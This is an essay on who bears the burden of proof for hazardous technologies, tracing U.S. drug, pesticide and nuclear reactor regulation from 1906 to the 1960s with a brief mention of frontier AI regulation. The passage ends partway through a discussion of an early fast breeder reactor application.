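# The burden of proof for hazardous technologies, from drugs and reactors to frontier AI

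## What a burden of proof is in safety regulation

A burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries it, so jurors who have a reasonable doubt must acquit. In safety regulation it falls either on the company, which must show that its drug, pesticide or reactor is safe enough to use, or on a public authority, which must show that the product is dangerous before restricting it. The choice matters most for new technologies, because nobody knows much about them yet. The U.S. Congress faced this choice for drugs in 1906, and legislatures face it today for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

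A dispute over benzene shows how much can depend on this rule. Benzene is an industrial solvent and a component of petrol, and by the late 1970s researchers had shown that workers who breathed a lot of it were more likely to get leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency for workplace safety, cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. The new limit would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers, at a capital cost OSHA estimated at about $266 million. Industry groups sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in 1980.

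There was little evidence on exposure at or below 10 ppm. Researchers at Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths in a group of 594 workers, where they would have expected 0.2, and those three had apparently never worked in more than 2 to 9 ppm. But the researchers declined to call this proof, because all three workers had probably handled other suspected carcinogens and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure. An industry witness estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA thought the data too poor for any such estimate and applied its standing policy of assuming that a carcinogen has no safe level unless industry proves otherwise, and setting the limit as low as is feasible for industry.

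Under that policy OSHA was almost certain to prevail, since nobody could prove a safe level. The Court struck down the 1 ppm limit. Four justices held that OSHA had no power to put the burden on industry, and three of them added that OSHA had to show that 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. A fifth justice voted against the limit on constitutional grounds, and four dissented. The lead opinion did not find that 10 ppm was safe. It also pointed out that, in pesticide law, Congress had required manufacturers to establish the safety of their products. Under a statute like that, the same evidence would probably have saved the limit.

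OSHA later gathered more data (*More Lessons from Early Warnings*, The Synergist, 2016) and restored the 1 ppm limit in *Benzene* (1987). *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, by researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The industry witness's figure implies about three cancer deaths over nine years, though the two estimates do not cover quite the same workers. The Mount Sinai range is very wide, and it depends on assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose, which was close to the point in dispute.

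### The parts of the burden

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two duties, which the Supreme Court separated in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is the duty to present evidence, which in safety regulation mostly means running and paying for tests. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

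The 1994 decision concerned cases in which the evidence is evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko had mined coal for 31 years and claimed benefits for black lung disease. The judge found each side's evidence equally strong and ruled for him, because the Department of Labor's practice was to decide such cases in the claimant's favor. The Court rejected that practice. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the party asking for a rule or order has the burden of persuasion unless another statute provides otherwise. The benzene opinion had relied on the same provision to leave the burden with OSHA, because Congress had not shifted it in the workplace safety act.

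A burden of proof also includes a standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be, and a default, which is what people may do while the question is undecided. The default can favor the side that bears the burden of persuasion. For example, a legislature can require makers to prove that their products are safe but let them sell until the authority has finished its review, so that a slow review benefits the maker.

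Legislators combine these parts into three basic regimes, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the authority does nothing.

- **After-the-fact enforcement:** the product stays on sale, because the authority must prove a violation to remove it.
- **Notification:** the maker tells the authority in advance and may go ahead once a set period passes without an objection. Much depends on whether the authority can stop the clock to demand more data.
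- **Premarket approval:** the product stays off the market until the authority says yes.

Most countries assign the burden of proof differently for different products. In the European Union, consumers must in most cases show that a product already on the market is dangerous, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, according to EUR-Lex's official summary *The precautionary principle*.

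Five questions are enough to describe any such regime. For benzene after the 1980 decision, the answers in the lead opinion were these:

1. *Who must show something?* OSHA.
2. *What must they show?* That long-term exposure to 10 ppm poses a significant risk to health. The justices left OSHA to decide what counts as significant, but suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly does not and that one in a thousand well might.
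3. *How convincingly?* More likely than not, which is far short of scientific certainty.
4. *With what evidence?* The best available, which could include studies of workers, animal experiments and cautious assumptions with reputable scientific support.
5. *What is allowed meanwhile?* Exposure up to 10 ppm.

### Two errors and their cost

A regulator who decides under uncertainty can let a harmful product through or restrict a harmless one. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, borrows terms from statistics and calls the first a Type II error, or false negative, and the second a Type I error, or false positive. No allocation of the burden of proof avoids both. Presuming danger rather than safety will lead to fewer Type II errors but more Type I errors.

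An example with invented numbers shows how the default affects the expected loss. A company wants to sell a new solvent. Each year of sales is worth $10 million to society if the solvent is harmless and costs society $60 million if it is harmful. A two-year test will show which it is, and the regulator has to decide whether to allow sales in the meantime. Allowing them causes a loss only if the solvent is harmful, while making the company wait causes a loss only if it is harmless.

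| Assumption | Expected loss if sale goes ahead | Expected loss if sale waits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of harm, and the harm stops when sales stop | 0.1 × 60 × 2 = 12 | 0.9 × 10 × 2 = 18 |
| 20% chance of harm, and the harm stops when sales stop | 0.2 × 60 × 2 = 24 | 0.8 × 10 × 2 = 16 |
| 10% chance of harm, plus 300 of damage that no ban can undo | 0.1 × (120 + 300) = 42 | 0.9 × 10 × 2 = 18 |

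Sale is the better default at a 10% chance of harm and waiting is better at 20%, with the break-even point at one in seven. In the bottom row, the harm is also irreversible, because a harmful solvent gets into groundwater as soon as sales begin. The test result then comes too late to prevent the damage, so waiting becomes the better default at any chance of harm above about 4.5%.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If the product were a cancer drug, the benefits lost during the test would include lives. The length of the test also matters. In the bottom row, the average loss is 9 for each year of waiting, compared with an initial 30 plus 6 for each year of sale, so sale would again be the better default if the test took more than ten years. If the test settles nothing, the side with the burden of persuasion loses permanently.

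In practice, the dispute is usually about the chance of harm. One response is to ignore that chance and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends this rule for AI, arguing that the possible harm is catastrophic and that nobody can put precise odds on it. In the bottom row, the worst outcome is a loss of 420 from sale and 20 from waiting, so maximin favours waiting. But it also favours waiting in the top row (120 against 20), and would do so even if the chance of harm were one in a million. Tokson limits the rule to nontrivial risks of catastrophe, which seems right, but deciding which risks are nontrivial requires a rough judgement of probability.

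### What a clean record proves

A company that carries the burden will often try to discharge it by testing a product many times and finding nothing wrong. A simple calculation shows how much that proves. Suppose the product fails with probability *p* on each trial, and *n* independent trials have produced no failures. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left standing is the one for which

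(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which says that if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

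The benzene figures show how demanding this is. To rule out a risk of one in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 workers with no leukaemia cases, and to rule out one in a billion it would need three billion. If the Dow researchers had found no leukaemia among their 594 workers, they could have excluded only risks above roughly one in 200.

The rule also makes three assumptions. The trials must be independent, so 3,000 workers at one unusually well-ventilated plant count for much less than 3,000 workers across the industry. The failure rate must be the same in testing as in use, an assumption that fails if customers use the product in ways the testers did not try. Observers must catch every failure, which they cannot do in a short study if the harm is a cancer that appears decades after exposure. The 95% means that a run this long without a failure would occur less than one time in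 twenty if the true rate were above the bound, not that the product has a 95% chance of being that safe.

### Who should carry it

The usual case for placing the burden on the maker is that it knows the product best, can pay for the tests and collects the profit. Sachs's main argument is about incentives. When the agency must prove harm, a company gains by not studying its product, since the results could only be used against it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "strategic ignorance". A company that has to prove safety needs good data to sell anything. Sachs also argues that those who profit from imposing a risk on the public should have to justify it, and that lawsuits work badly as a remedy when the harm is spread over many people and appears years later.

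On the other side, nobody can prove the complete absence of harm, because the bound of 3/*n* shrinks as testing goes on but never reaches zero. This objection has force against a law that demands zero risk but little against one that demands an acceptably low risk, which is all that Sachs defends. Cost is a more serious problem. In the benzene opinion, the justices noted a government list of 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens and feared that OSHA's policy would impose enormous costs across industry for little discernible benefit. Delay can also lead to deaths when people need the product.

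The arguments about knowledge and money mainly concern the burden of production. A legislature could accept them and order companies to test their products, but still leave the burden of persuasion on the agency. Sachs would presumably reply that a company with nothing to gain from a thorough test will not run one. That seems plausible, but it is an empirical claim that can be checked against how companies have behaved under actual regulatory regimes.

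Much of this debate concerns the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before the science is settled. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmentalists adopted in 1998, contains a stronger version that puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle, and reported that most experts do not think it requires a ban or reversing the burden of proof by itself. The European Union has nonetheless relied on it for some strict rules, including those on genetically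 modified crops.

The law professor Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong version. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepts the weak version but argues that the strong one forbids every option, because every option carries risks. Strict drug testing protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Even the expense of a regulation can be a risk, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. The lowest estimate he cites, which he does not vouch for, is one death for every $7 million spent, so a $200 million rule could lead to as many as 30 deaths. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he concludes that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all".

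Sachs replies that the principle is narrower than this. It applies only to serious threats, the precaution can be a warning label or a restriction on use as well as a ban, and the maker can lift it by showing that the risk is acceptable. His strongest reply seems to be that legislators have to choose some default. Sunstein is right that general advice to be careful cannot tell a regulator whether to approve a drug. But a drug statute has to settle who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and in American law the burden usually stays with the agency if the statute leaves this open. Sunstein's objection still holds to the extent that legislators should count the losses on both sides when they choose a default.

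Timing makes the choice harder. The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now known as Collingridge's dilemma: people know too little about a new technology's harms to control it well, and by the time they know enough, too many interests depend on it. Benzene was well into that later stage by 1980. American companies had produced about 11 billion pounds of it in 1976, and nobody proposed giving it up. Requiring approval before first use is one way to control a technology while that is still easy, but it also holds back the experience from which people would learn about its harms.

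The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways that regulators can anticipate, such as by releasing known pollutants. Even for these well-understood risks, controls have often come late and then caught up, as with pollution from cars. The article counts this as a success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

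## 1906 to 1947: the government had to prove harm from drugs and pesticides

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was the first general federal law on medicines in the United States. Under it, anyone could sell any drug without telling the government first. If the Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found a problem with a product, the government could prosecute the seller or ask a court to seize the goods. In either case, the government had to prove that the drug was adulterated or misbranded.

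A drug was adulterated if it fell short of the strength or purity its maker claimed, or of the standard in an official handbook such as the U.S. Pharmacopoeia. It was misbranded if its label was false or misleading, or if it contained any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, that the label did not list. The listing requirement led many manufacturers to drop those ingredients rather than name them. But neither offence depended on whether the drug was dangerous. The law professor Cavers points out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the FDA could not stop the sale of a lethal drug if it matched its stated strength and had a lawful label. The rule for food was stricter, because a food was adulterated if it contained an added poison that might injure health. Congress could not simply extend that rule to drugs, because many useful drugs are poisonous at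 the wrong dose.

### From false claims to fraud

The government's main weapon against quack medicine was the ban on labels that were "false or misleading in any particular". In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the government used the ban against the seller of a supposed cancer cure and lost. The Supreme Court held that the ban covered only false statements about a product's identity, such as its ingredients, not false claims about what it could cure. In *The Crystallization of American Drug Law*, Ferg and Morrow trace the justices' wariness of judging medical claims to a 1902 case about a school of magnetic healing, in which the Court saw no precise standard for choosing between rival schools of medicine.

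Congress responded with the Sherley Amendment of 1912, which brought curative claims back within the law, but only if they were "false and fraudulent". The government now had to prove that the seller intended to deceive, as well as that the claim was false, which was a heavier burden than the words of the 1906 Act had suggested. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1916, in a case about a tuberculosis remedy called Eckman's Alterative, reasoning that Congress had deliberately left out claims on which people honestly disagree. A federal appeals court relaxed the test slightly in 1917 by allowing the conviction of a seller who had shown wanton disregard for the truth.

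The amendment protected sellers who sincerely believed in a useless drug. The historian Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, describes Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made from milk sugar and horsetail, a common weed. Some diabetics were taking it instead of insulin, which would have kept them alive. When the FDA brought a fraud case in the 1930s, the seller produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched some of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The seller still won, because the letters suggested that he believed in his product. Even a successful case could be slow and expensive. Cavers reports that the government spent ten years and $75,000 forcing the maker of a product once sold as horse liniment to remove tuberculosis claims from its label.

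### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors had safely prescribed sulfanilamide, the first sulfa drug, as a tablet or powder for streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. According to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*, the solvent made up 72% of the finished product.

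The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required it. A few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, where researchers had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

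The first shipments went out in early September. On October 11 the American Medical Association (AMA) heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying, and its laboratory identified the solvent as the cause. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later from a physician in New York. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back but had not said that it was lethal, so the FDA had to insist on a second, stronger message. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles, one of which an inspector found on a patient's grave. The bottles were often hard to trace because some druggists had sold the elixir to strangers and some doctors had kept no records.

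They and local officials recovered all of the 240 gallons except about six, which patients had drunk. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports 105 deaths (71 adults and 34 children), while Ferg and Morrow report 107. Many of the children had only had sore throats. The victims' kidneys failed, and they were in severe pain for one to three weeks.

The FDA carried out 25 seizures, all on the ground that the product was misbranded, because an "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it. The maximum penalty for the company was a fine of $26,000. Watkins killed himself. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, expressed regret but denied responsibility, on the ground that there had been no error in making the product.

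### The 1938 Act

Eight months after the deaths came to light, President Roosevelt signed the U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938). For the first time, the maker of a new drug had to submit evidence of its safety before selling it. The procedure had five steps:

1. **Deciding whether the drug is new.** A drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the use on its label, or if they did so only because of recent tests and few people had yet used it. Congress grandfathered drugs already covered by the 1906 Act, as long as their labels kept the same claims about use.
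2. **Applying.** The maker had to submit full reports of its safety investigations, along with the ingredients, composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label, plus any samples that the authorities requested.
3. **Waiting.** The application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, could postpone that date by written notice, but to no later than 180 days after filing.
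4. **Refusal.** To block the drug, the Secretary had to offer the maker a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect. He had to refuse if the maker had not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", if the results showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe, if the manufacturing was inadequate, or if he had too little information to decide.
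5. **Suspension.** Once an application was in effect, the Secretary could suspend it if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe, or if the maker had misstated a material fact.

This was a notification regime in which the FDA had one chance to block a drug before sales began. If the FDA objected in time, the maker carried the burden of persuasion, because inconclusive tests were enough for a refusal. If it did not object, the maker could sell the drug, even if nobody had read the application. Once sales had begun, the burden returned to the government. An ambiguous report of liver damage could therefore keep a drug off the market during the review but would not be enough to remove it a year later.

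The government still policed old drugs only after they were on sale, but its cases became easier to prove. The FDA could now act against any drug that was dangerous when taken as its label directed, and it no longer had to prove fraud to challenge a false curative claim. It still had to prove in court that the drug was dangerous or the claim was false.

Congress did not specify which tests a drug company had to run, so the standard depended on what FDA reviewers asked for. Junod reports that reviewers could request animal studies, including autopsies, but that the law did not require a company to test a drug on animals before giving it to people. Reviewers also relied on laboratory analysis and often consulted academic specialists. The FDA did not regulate how companies ran clinical trials until 1961, and its main leverage was that it could delay a drug by asking for more data.

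Reviewers were officially judging only safety, but they could not ignore whether a drug worked. They rejected worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes as unsafe, presumably because a patient who relied on one might go without effective care. Ferg and Morrow describe how this led reviewers to weigh benefits against risks, so a cancer drug could be more dangerous than a flu remedy and still reach the market.

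The FDA received over 6,000 new drug applications in the first nine years, or about 13 a week, according to *Part III*, a chapter of its official history. Despite this heavy workload, Congress kept automatic approval until 1962.

### Pesticides

Pesticide law began as a way to protect farmers from bad products. The Insecticide Act of 1910, modeled on the 1906 drug law, banned adulterated and misbranded insecticides and fungicides from interstate trade but required no registration or testing before sale. Paris green, an arsenic compound that farmers used on crops, had to contain at least 50% arsenious oxide, so the law effectively set a minimum amount of poison. A product that injured the treated plants could count as adulterated, but the law had no equivalent rule for products that injured people.

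Pesticide residues on fruit and vegetables came under the food law. The FDA set limits for lead and arsenic, but these had no legal force. If a grower contested a seizure, the agency had to prove both that the fruit exceeded the limit and that the excess was dangerous to health. Cavers writes that it was exceedingly difficult to persuade a jury of the danger when the amount of poison looked infinitesimal. The 1938 Act eased the burden by letting the Secretary issue limits with the force of law. The government could then settle the question of danger once, in a regulation, and afterwards had to show only that the residue exceeded the limit.

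Apple growers saw that this would hurt them, so they campaigned for judges to reach their own conclusions on the science behind each limit. They persuaded a House committee to adopt part of their plan. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, said he would rather keep the 1906 law than accept the new one with that provision, and Congress passed a weaker version.

In 1947 Congress replaced the 1910 Act with the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). By then farmers were using DDT and other new synthetic chemicals. Makers now had to register each product with the Department of Agriculture before shipping it across state lines, and submit its label, including the directions for use and all claims made for the product. They had to describe their tests only if the Secretary asked. The law now covered human safety, since it treated a product as misbranded if it injured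 people when used as directed.

FIFRA resembled a licensing system, but a procedure known as registration under protest let makers register products over the government's objections. If the Secretary thought that a product or its label broke the law, he had to tell the maker what was wrong and allow time for corrections. The maker could reply in writing that none were necessary and insist on registration. The Secretary then had to register the product, with a written warning that it appeared to violate the Act. The maker could sell it, and the government's remedy was to go to court and prove the violation.

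This was weaker than the drug law of nine years earlier. An FDA objection, if upheld after a hearing, kept a new drug off the market, whereas an objection to a pesticide led only to a warning letter. The Secretary also could not take a dangerous pesticide off the market by cancelling its registration, because the maker could insist on a new registration under protest. Still, the department learned from registration what companies were selling, and a maker that had been warned could not easily plead ignorance later. Congress abolished registration under protest in 1964.

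### What the disaster changed

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars of regulation commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The 1938 Act is a less clear example than it looks, because much of it was drafted before anyone had taken the elixir. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the original bill, which Cavers helped draft, in June 1933. It already included the ban on drugs that were dangerous when used as directed, the end of the fraud requirement and legally binding limits on poisons in food.

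All of these measures left the government to prove its case. The drafters had instructions to keep the existing system, in which the FDA acted as a police force, and Cavers thought a broad licensing scheme would have had no chance in Congress. He concedes that the elixir might well have killed people even if the 1933 bill had been law; the FDA would only have had a better reason to seize it.

The disaster led Congress to require review of new drugs before sale. In late 1937 Copeland introduced a separate bill that would bar the sale of a new drug until the Secretary found it "not unsafe for use", and the Senate passed it without debate the following May. On its face, the bill required premarket approval. Congress enacted a similar House bill as part of the main Act, but the final version let the maker sell the drug unless the FDA objected in time. The deaths therefore seem to have shifted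 the burden of proof, but only for new drugs and only when the FDA objected.

The poisonings had much less influence on the other disputes. In March 1938, five months later, Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which Cavers considered a poor enforcer, and the apple growers were still fighting in June. The public was also less aroused than one might expect. Ferg and Morrow credit a powerful grass-roots demand for a better law, but Cavers recalls that five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. People may well have been angry about the deaths without following what Congress did.

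Earlier drug injuries did not have this effect. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for years. The elixir may have had more effect because it killed about a hundred people within weeks and the cause was obvious. It also helped that supporters of a bill already before Congress could add the new provision to it. In the roughly comparable case of pesticides, no similar poisoning preceded the 1947 Act, and Congress left the burden of proof on the government even though it had the drug law as a model.

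## 1946 to 1974: reactors needed a licence before there was any record of accidents

In 1947, Congress let companies sell pesticides over the government's objections, but it did not let them own nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for military reasons, and had created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to enter the field, but only with a licence from the AEC. Congress therefore required premarket approval for commercial reactors before anyone had built one, and without a disaster like Elixir Sulfanilamide to prompt it.

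The earlier monopoly seems to explain why applicants carried the burden of proof. Unlike drug and pesticide makers, which had businesses to defend when Congress began to regulate them, electricity companies had no reactors to lose, and a licensing system was better for them than a ban. Congress also had reasons to want the industry to grow quickly. Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) says that Congress acted in 1954 mostly to keep America's lead in nuclear technology and to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses, rather than because the country needed the electricity.

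The 1954 Act therefore told the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Members of Congress had considered setting up two agencies, but Mazuzan and Walker report in *The Structure of Atomic Regulation* (1984) that there were too few nuclear experts to staff both. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, told his colleagues in 1955 that the great danger they faced was that "unnecessary regulation" would end the technology before it got started. Congress also pressed the AEC to show results. A bill requiring the agency itself to build six pilot plants narrowly failed in 1956.

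### The two-step licence

A company needed a construction permit to start building and an operating licence to load fuel. For the permit, the AEC had to find "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at the chosen site without undue risk to public health and safety. For the licence, it had to find that the finished plant would give the public "adequate protection". Adequate protection is the required level of safety, while reasonable assurance is the standard of proof. Neither was defined numerically. Rogers McCullough chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviewed applications. He told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

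The default favoured caution because a reactor stayed shut until the AEC acted, so the applicant bore the burden of any delay. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. One electricity executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

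### Evidence without experience

A drug company could test a new compound on animals, but nobody could cause a serious reactor accident near a city in order to study it. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the AEC's first reactor safety committee from 1947, wrote that "the trials had to be on paper". His committee asked the designers of each government reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if they could, they judged the analysis inadequate.

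By 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report on each planned reactor. The designers had to list the reactor's dangerous features, give the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind their analysis, and estimate the damage if the safeguards failed. The report was an early version of what engineers now call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The report's weakness was that it covered only the accidents somebody had thought of. The first engineer on Teller's committee argued that safeguards should come from experience rather than theory, and resigned after one meeting.

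Distance offered some protection even against accidents that nobody had foreseen. By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for the radius of the "exclusion area", the land around a reactor to which the operator had to control access:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*,

where *R* is in miles and *P* is the reactor's thermal power (its output of heat) in kilowatts. The committee assumed that the reactor had no building capable of containing an accident and that half of its radioactive fission products escaped in a cloud. Even at the edge of the area, a person would receive 300 roentgens of radiation, an extremely severe dose.

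For a 10-megawatt reactor, *P* is 10,000 and the radius is one mile. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, roughly a third of which becomes electricity. *P* is then 3,000,000, so the radius is about 17.3 miles and the area about 940 square miles, almost the land area of Rhode Island. Few power companies could have controlled that much land. Power companies also wanted to build close to the cities they served, because long transmission lines were expensive.

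Engineers therefore turned to containment, a gastight steel or concrete structure around the reactor. General Electric set the precedent with a government reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany and two neighbouring cities. According to an early siting paper, now in the archive of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor, containment had become standard for power reactors because adequate exclusion distances "are not feasible".

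### The maximum credible accident

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged a containment building by whether it could withstand the "maximum credible accident". The AEC's *Reactor Site Criteria*, a draft rule that followed an unpopular first attempt in May 1959, defined this as the accident with the most hazardous release of radioactive material of any that could credibly happen in the reactor's lifetime. For commercial reactors, it came to mean a break in a large pipe, followed by a loss of cooling water and melting fuel, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an online history of the period.

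The draft contained a sample calculation with these steps:

1. The accident releases all of the reactor's radioactive noble gases, half of its halogens (chiefly iodine) and 2% of its solids into the building. Half of the released halogens stick to surfaces inside.
2. The building stays intact but leaks 0.1% of its air per day.
3. The wind carries the leak towards people in unfavourable weather.
4. A person who stands at the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours receives no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (For gamma rays, one rem equals one roentgen.)

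The whole-body limit was a twelfth of the dose in the 1948 formula, yet the exclusion distance for a 1,500-megawatt reactor fell from about 12.2 miles to 0.59, mainly because of the leak rate. At 0.1% a day, only about one part in 12,000 of the contaminated air escapes in two hours, whereas the old formula assumed that half of all the fission products escaped into the open air. People could now live just outside the exclusion area, as long as the authorities could evacuate them in time. For a reactor of this size, the evacuation area extended 13.3 miles, and the suggested distance from any town of more than 25,000 people was 17.7 miles.

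These distances were only a starting point, and the AEC could approve a site that missed them or reject one that met them. It acknowledged that some of the assumptions were "not susceptible of proof by experimental or empirical data". The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought that experts had not reviewed the data enough to put numbers in a formal regulation. Where there were gaps, it suggested using the most pessimistic value unless the applicant could show good reason for a lower one, so missing evidence would count against the applicant. The AEC issued its final siting rule in 1962.

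Before then, the committee judged sites case by case and could be lenient. In 1958 it reviewed a small reactor next to the growing town of Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant calculated that someone at the boundary might receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid over eight hours. The later draft's limit was one-sixteenth of that, over two hours. The committee and the AEC's staff considered the figure much too high to accept as a standard. They still recommended the site, provided that the containment met its specified leak rate and the applicant acquired more land.

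The AEC extended the same reasoning to "design-basis accidents", the accidents that a plant must be able to withstand. Applicants met the burden of proof by showing that the plant could cope with each one, under pessimistic assumptions and with backup equipment for important systems. They did not have to say how likely the accidents were, or protect against accidents that the AEC considered too improbable to include. Engineers could answer this narrower question without an operating record, but a plant could pass and still be unsafe if the AEC had left out an accident that was likely enough to matter.

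### The worst case and who would pay for it

Congress also wanted to know what would happen if the safeguards failed. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory studied this in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1957 report usually known as WASH-740. They modelled a reactor with a thermal power of 500 megawatts. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the reactor was 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the worst case, it lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The researchers estimated that this could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

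The report described such an accident as extremely unlikely. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the AEC put the chance at around one in a million per year of reactor operation, based on a poll of experts, and conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. The AEC was far from being able to check this estimate. By the rule of three, ruling out anything worse than one in a million would take about three million reactor-years without such an accident, or 30,000 years with 100 reactors. By 1962 the country had six sizeable power reactors in operation.

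When Brookhaven updated its study in the mid-1960s, it estimated worse consequences because reactors had become larger. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. This time the AEC also paid for a formal probability estimate. With limited operating data, its contractor could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered the probability estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

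Industry leaders also thought a disaster unlikely, but they were unwilling to risk their companies on that judgment. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other industry could get but less than 1% of the damage estimated in WASH-740. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said that his company would not load fuel at its Indian Point plant near New York City without more cover. A General Electric manager told Congress that without it his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

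Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The government would pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and nobody would be liable for more than the combined $560 million. Walker and Wellock report that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. The $560 million was 8% of the damage estimated in WASH-740's worst case. Congress could vote to pay more but was not required to.

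The Act moved much of the financial risk of an accident from companies to taxpayers and people living near reactors. Victims may still have been better off, since few electricity companies could have paid $560 million themselves. But the Act weakened the incentive for safety that lawsuits would otherwise have created. Companies still had to persuade the AEC that their reactors were safe, and public safety now depended more on how strictly the AEC reviewed their applications.

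### Construction before proof

The AEC had already been flexible in an earlier case. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of electricity companies, applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, designed to produce more fuel than it used, and engineers had much less experience with this type than with water-cooled reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

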